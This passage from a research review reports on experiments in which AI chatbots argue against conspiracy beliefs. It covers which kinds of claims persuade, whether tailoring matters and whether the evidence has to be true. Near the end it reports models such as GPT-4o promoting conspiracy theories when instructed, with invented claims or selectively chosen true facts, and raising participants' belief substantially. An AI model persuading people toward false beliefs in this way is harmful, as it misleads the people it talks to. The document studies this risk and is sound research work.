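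It may also be impossible to write a good rebuttal that builds no rapport. Answering someone's reasons one by one is a way of taking that person seriously, and some participants in Study 1 said they valued this. GPT-4o could have given such a message a low rapport score just because it expressed no sympathy. To learn how much this matters, researchers would need to vary warmth and evidence independently and ask participants how well understood they felt.

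## What kind of facts matter, and do they have to be true?

The No Facts condition excluded both specific facts and logical arguments. Costello and colleagues broke the conversations down into individual claims to see what kinds of evidence the AI used.

### Specific facts and logical arguments

They used GPT-4.1 to extract about 58,000 claims from the AI's messages in both studies, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to sort the claims into six types.

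| Type of claim | Example | Share in Study 1 | Share in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific empirical | A horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag | 47.4% | 37.2% |
| Logical | A faked landing would have required thousands of people to stay silent | 4.1% | 16.4% |
| How to weigh evidence | A motive is not evidence | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Moral or political | Allowing such an attack would be a terrible crime | 6.2% | 1.7% |
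| Background | Kennedy and Oswald went to the same hospital | 24.1% | 22.5% |
| Too general to check | Governments hide things, mostly for military reasons | 15.2% | 18.9% |

In the No Facts condition of Study 1, the AI averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. Logical claims also fell, from about one per conversation to about one in every ten conversations.

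Across 1,963 conversations from both studies, belief did not fall further when a conversation contained more specific facts, which suggests that their number was not decisive. Ten extra specific empirical claims made almost no difference to the expected belief reduction (95% confidence interval from 1 point less to 0.9 points more). Belief did fall further, by 1.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.64), when the share of a conversation's claims that were logical was 10 percentage points higher.

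This is weak evidence that logic persuades people better than facts do. The association was less clear when the researchers counted logical claims instead of measuring their share. The AI also used a larger share of logical claims against theories that a fact-checking model judged false, so a high share may partly reflect how easy a theory was to rebut. Only about 5% of the people whose belief fell mentioned the argument that a large conspiracy would be impossible to hide.

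The randomly assigned conditions are better evidence of how many facts are enough. The AI made 7.9 specific empirical claims per conversation in the Concise condition, 12.5 in the Baseline treatment and 17.7 in Just-the-Facts. Belief did not fall further in the conditions with more claims.

Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was staged because the flag waved needs to hear about the rod that held the flag out, and other facts about the Apollo programme may add nothing. This fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly, which would require varying how relevant the facts are while keeping their number the same.

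### Who responds to counterevidence?

In Study 2, the effect of the AI conversation did not detectably depend on how much participants had already heard against their conspiracy belief. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they had heard many arguments against the belief and had discussed it with people who disagreed. For each extra point on that scale, the estimated effect of the conversation was 0.63 points smaller, with a credible interval from 3.56 points smaller to 2.27 points larger. If people keep a conspiracy belief because they have never heard the case against it, the AI should have less influence on those who have heard it.

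Two explanations fit this result. The AI may have offered arguments that were new even to people who had often debated the theory, or familiar arguments may work when someone applies them to a person's own reasons. Participants were not asked whether they already knew the specific arguments the AI used. Those who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak seemed to change their beliefs less, but the evidence for this is inconclusive (Bayes factor of 0.84).

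The conversations may also work better for people who are more willing to let evidence change their beliefs, a disposition called actively open-minded thinking. About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, participants answered six questions about this disposition, including whether what you believe to be true matters more than the evidence against it. The conversation's effect was 3.72 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness (95% credible interval 0.54 to 6.95). People one standard deviation below average still changed by 12.2 points more than the control group.

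Participants answered these questions after the conversation, so changing their minds might have led them to describe themselves as more open-minded. Average open-mindedness was almost the same in the treatment and control groups, which makes this less likely. But the association itself is uncertain. The Bayes factor was 1.09, so the data are about equally probable whether or not the association exists.

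### Do the facts have to be tailored?

In every debunking condition of the 2026 paper, including Single Message, the AI had the participant's reasons for their belief, so neither experiment shows whether a standard list of facts would have worked as well.

Two experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* come closer to testing this. The first is the experiment on the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and the second took place about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of the event. Participants either discussed their view with a Google Gemini model for at least five rounds, read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event, or debated cats and dogs with the AI.

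In the Trump experiment, the debunking conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points more than the chat about pets and 5.6 points more than the fact sheet (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 9.7). In the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.5 points and 6.5 points (3.4 to 9.5), respectively. The fact sheet therefore lowered belief by only about a point more than the chat about pets. More people quit the debunking conversation than the fact sheet. Under worst-case assumptions about those who quit, the conversation's advantage over the fact sheet was still statistically clear in the Kirk experiment but not in the smaller Trump experiment.

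Tailoring could plausibly explain the gap, but the conversation also allowed replies and argued openly against the theory, whereas the fact sheet described the event. In the Single Message result, a tailored message kept most of the conversation's effect without any replies, so the lack of replies is unlikely to be the fact sheet's only weakness.

In the Trump experiment, the AI also reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even though few facts were available. The gunman had left no manifesto, and the public knew almost nothing about his motives. Compared with conversations about older conspiracy theories, the AI devoted about 10 percentage points fewer of its sentences to facts and reasoning. It used more of them to urge caution while so little was known, recommend credible sources and ask questions that prompted reflection. For example, it told one participant that a lack of full transparency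 is different from a deliberate cover-up. Belief may have fallen because the theories were new and their supporters had little evidence either.

If people learned this kind of caution, it might affect how they judge later events, but the evidence for this is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, police found another gunman on Trump's property. The odds of thinking that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people were about half as high among participants who had been in the debunking conversation as among the others. But after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church.

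Research on other subjects does not clearly show whether tailoring information to each person helps. *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) describes a test of a chatbot that answered people's questions about the vaccines. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy*, the number of people with positive views of vaccination rose by 37% among the 338 who used the chatbot, and hardly changed among 305 who read a short paragraph. The chatbot could give far more information than the paragraph, so its advantage may have come from the amount of information rather than from tailoring.

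In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested messages about controversial political issues in the United States. Messages customised to the reader, and messages that encouraged people to think through the issue interactively, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, examined tailoring on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Giving the model personal information about some participants, such as their initial opinion and written reasons for it, moved their opinions by an average of only 0.43 extra points on a 100-point scale.

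That small gain does not mean that generic facts would reduce conspiracy beliefs equally well. Even a model with no advance information about a person can answer the objections they raise, so both groups probably received some tailoring. People's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory may also vary more than their reasons for opposing a tax.

### Do facts matter as much on other subjects?

The closest parallel to the No Facts condition comes from research on elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models try to persuade voters during national campaigns. Brief conversations moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested models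 that could not make factual claims. Costello and colleagues write that this restriction "dramatically reduced their persuasiveness".

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The AI was less persuasive when told to use deep canvassing than when given that basic instruction.

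The strategies that led the AI to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade people more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which the number of specific claims did not predict how much belief fell. The results may differ partly because Hackenburg and colleagues compared randomly assigned strategies, whereas the conspiracy analysis compared conversations in which the number of claims was left to the AI. The political conversations also averaged only 5.6 checkable claims, so many may have had too few facts for more to be redundant.

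That cannot be the whole explanation, because the most persuasive combinations in the political experiments averaged about 22 claims per conversation. Another possible reason is that an opinion about a policy can rest on many separate considerations, and each new fact may add one, whereas a conspiracy belief may rest on a few pieces of supposed evidence. Further facts could then stop helping once the AI has answered that evidence.

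The number of claims seems to matter for human persuaders as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and limiting how much the AI could deliver made it only about as persuasive as humans. This supports the idea that much of AI models' advantage comes from how much relevant information they can produce quickly.

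These results are not fully independent of the conspiracy research. Rand co-wrote both the election study and the work by Hackenburg and colleagues, and Costello and Pennycook co-wrote the election study. Argyle and colleagues are a separate team, but they tested customised and interactive messages, not the effect of removing facts.

### Does the evidence have to be true?

Most participants in the 2026 paper named a theory that is probably false. Costello and colleagues used Sonar Pro, an AI model that searches the web, to rate how true each theory was. It rated 70% of them false or mostly false in Study 1 and 73% in Study 2.

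The Baseline treatment worked slightly better on false beliefs. In Study 1, it lowered them by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for all focal beliefs. In No Facts, the drop was smaller for false beliefs (2.9 points) than for all focal beliefs (3.8 points). In Study 2, the Baseline treatment lowered belief by 14.0 points more than the control conversation among people with false beliefs, compared with 13.2 points among all participants.

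The topics with the largest drops in belief included the moon landing (20.6 points) and the theory that 9/11 was an inside job (17.5). Among 17 people whose theory concerned MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments, belief did not fall on average. This pattern fits the idea that people respond to the quality of evidence, because better evidence exists against false theories than against true ones. But the differences are only suggestive, because the groups were often small and the effect relative to the control group did not differ reliably by topic.

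The AI also affected beliefs other than the false ones. The averages imply that the Baseline treatment lowered these beliefs by roughly 5 points in Study 1, and by roughly 11 points more than the control conversation did in Study 2. Some of these beliefs were vague or only partly true, so lower confidence may have been reasonable. Others were plausible, but the AI still had instructions to argue against them.

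People may respond to evidence and still end up believing something false. They can often see whether a claim, if true, would undermine one of their reasons for a belief, but they usually cannot tell during a conversation whether the claim is true. An invented statistic may therefore persuade them as well as a real one.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues report four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. In the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it.

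In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Arguments against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguments for it now raised belief by only 4.6. When the AI promoted conspiracies, its share of clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6%. When it argued against them, that share was below 5% with or without the instruction, which helps explain why the instruction weakened debunking so little.

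Some of the improvement came from conversations in which the AI did not promote the theory as instructed. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory accurately, it made no real attempt to do so and often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without the accuracy instruction.

An AI can mislead people with true statements by choosing facts that suggest a false conclusion and leaving out context. In one debunking conversation from the 2026 paper, the AI correctly described Operation Northwoods, a 1962 Pentagon proposal to stage incidents. Someone arguing that the government staged 9/11 could cite the same proposal without mentioning that nobody carried it out. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations promoting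 it that had the most accurate claims.

Attempts to make an AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people, since another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use invented information. A comment published by Science Media Centre Spain also stresses that neither this research nor the election study claims inaccurate information is more persuasive.

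Telling a model to be truthful does not guarantee that it will be. In a commentary on the election study, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". The AI also made a serious mistake in 34 debunking conversations during the Kirk experiment, telling participants that Kirk had not been murdered.

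Truth did have some advantages in the experiments on promoting conspiracies. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. False beliefs were also easy to correct. The researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its claims. People who had talked to standard GPT-4o ended up 3.2 points below their original level of belief. But outside an experiment, people may never receive a correction.

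The advantage was larger for what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI promoted the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points with any model.

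When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points.
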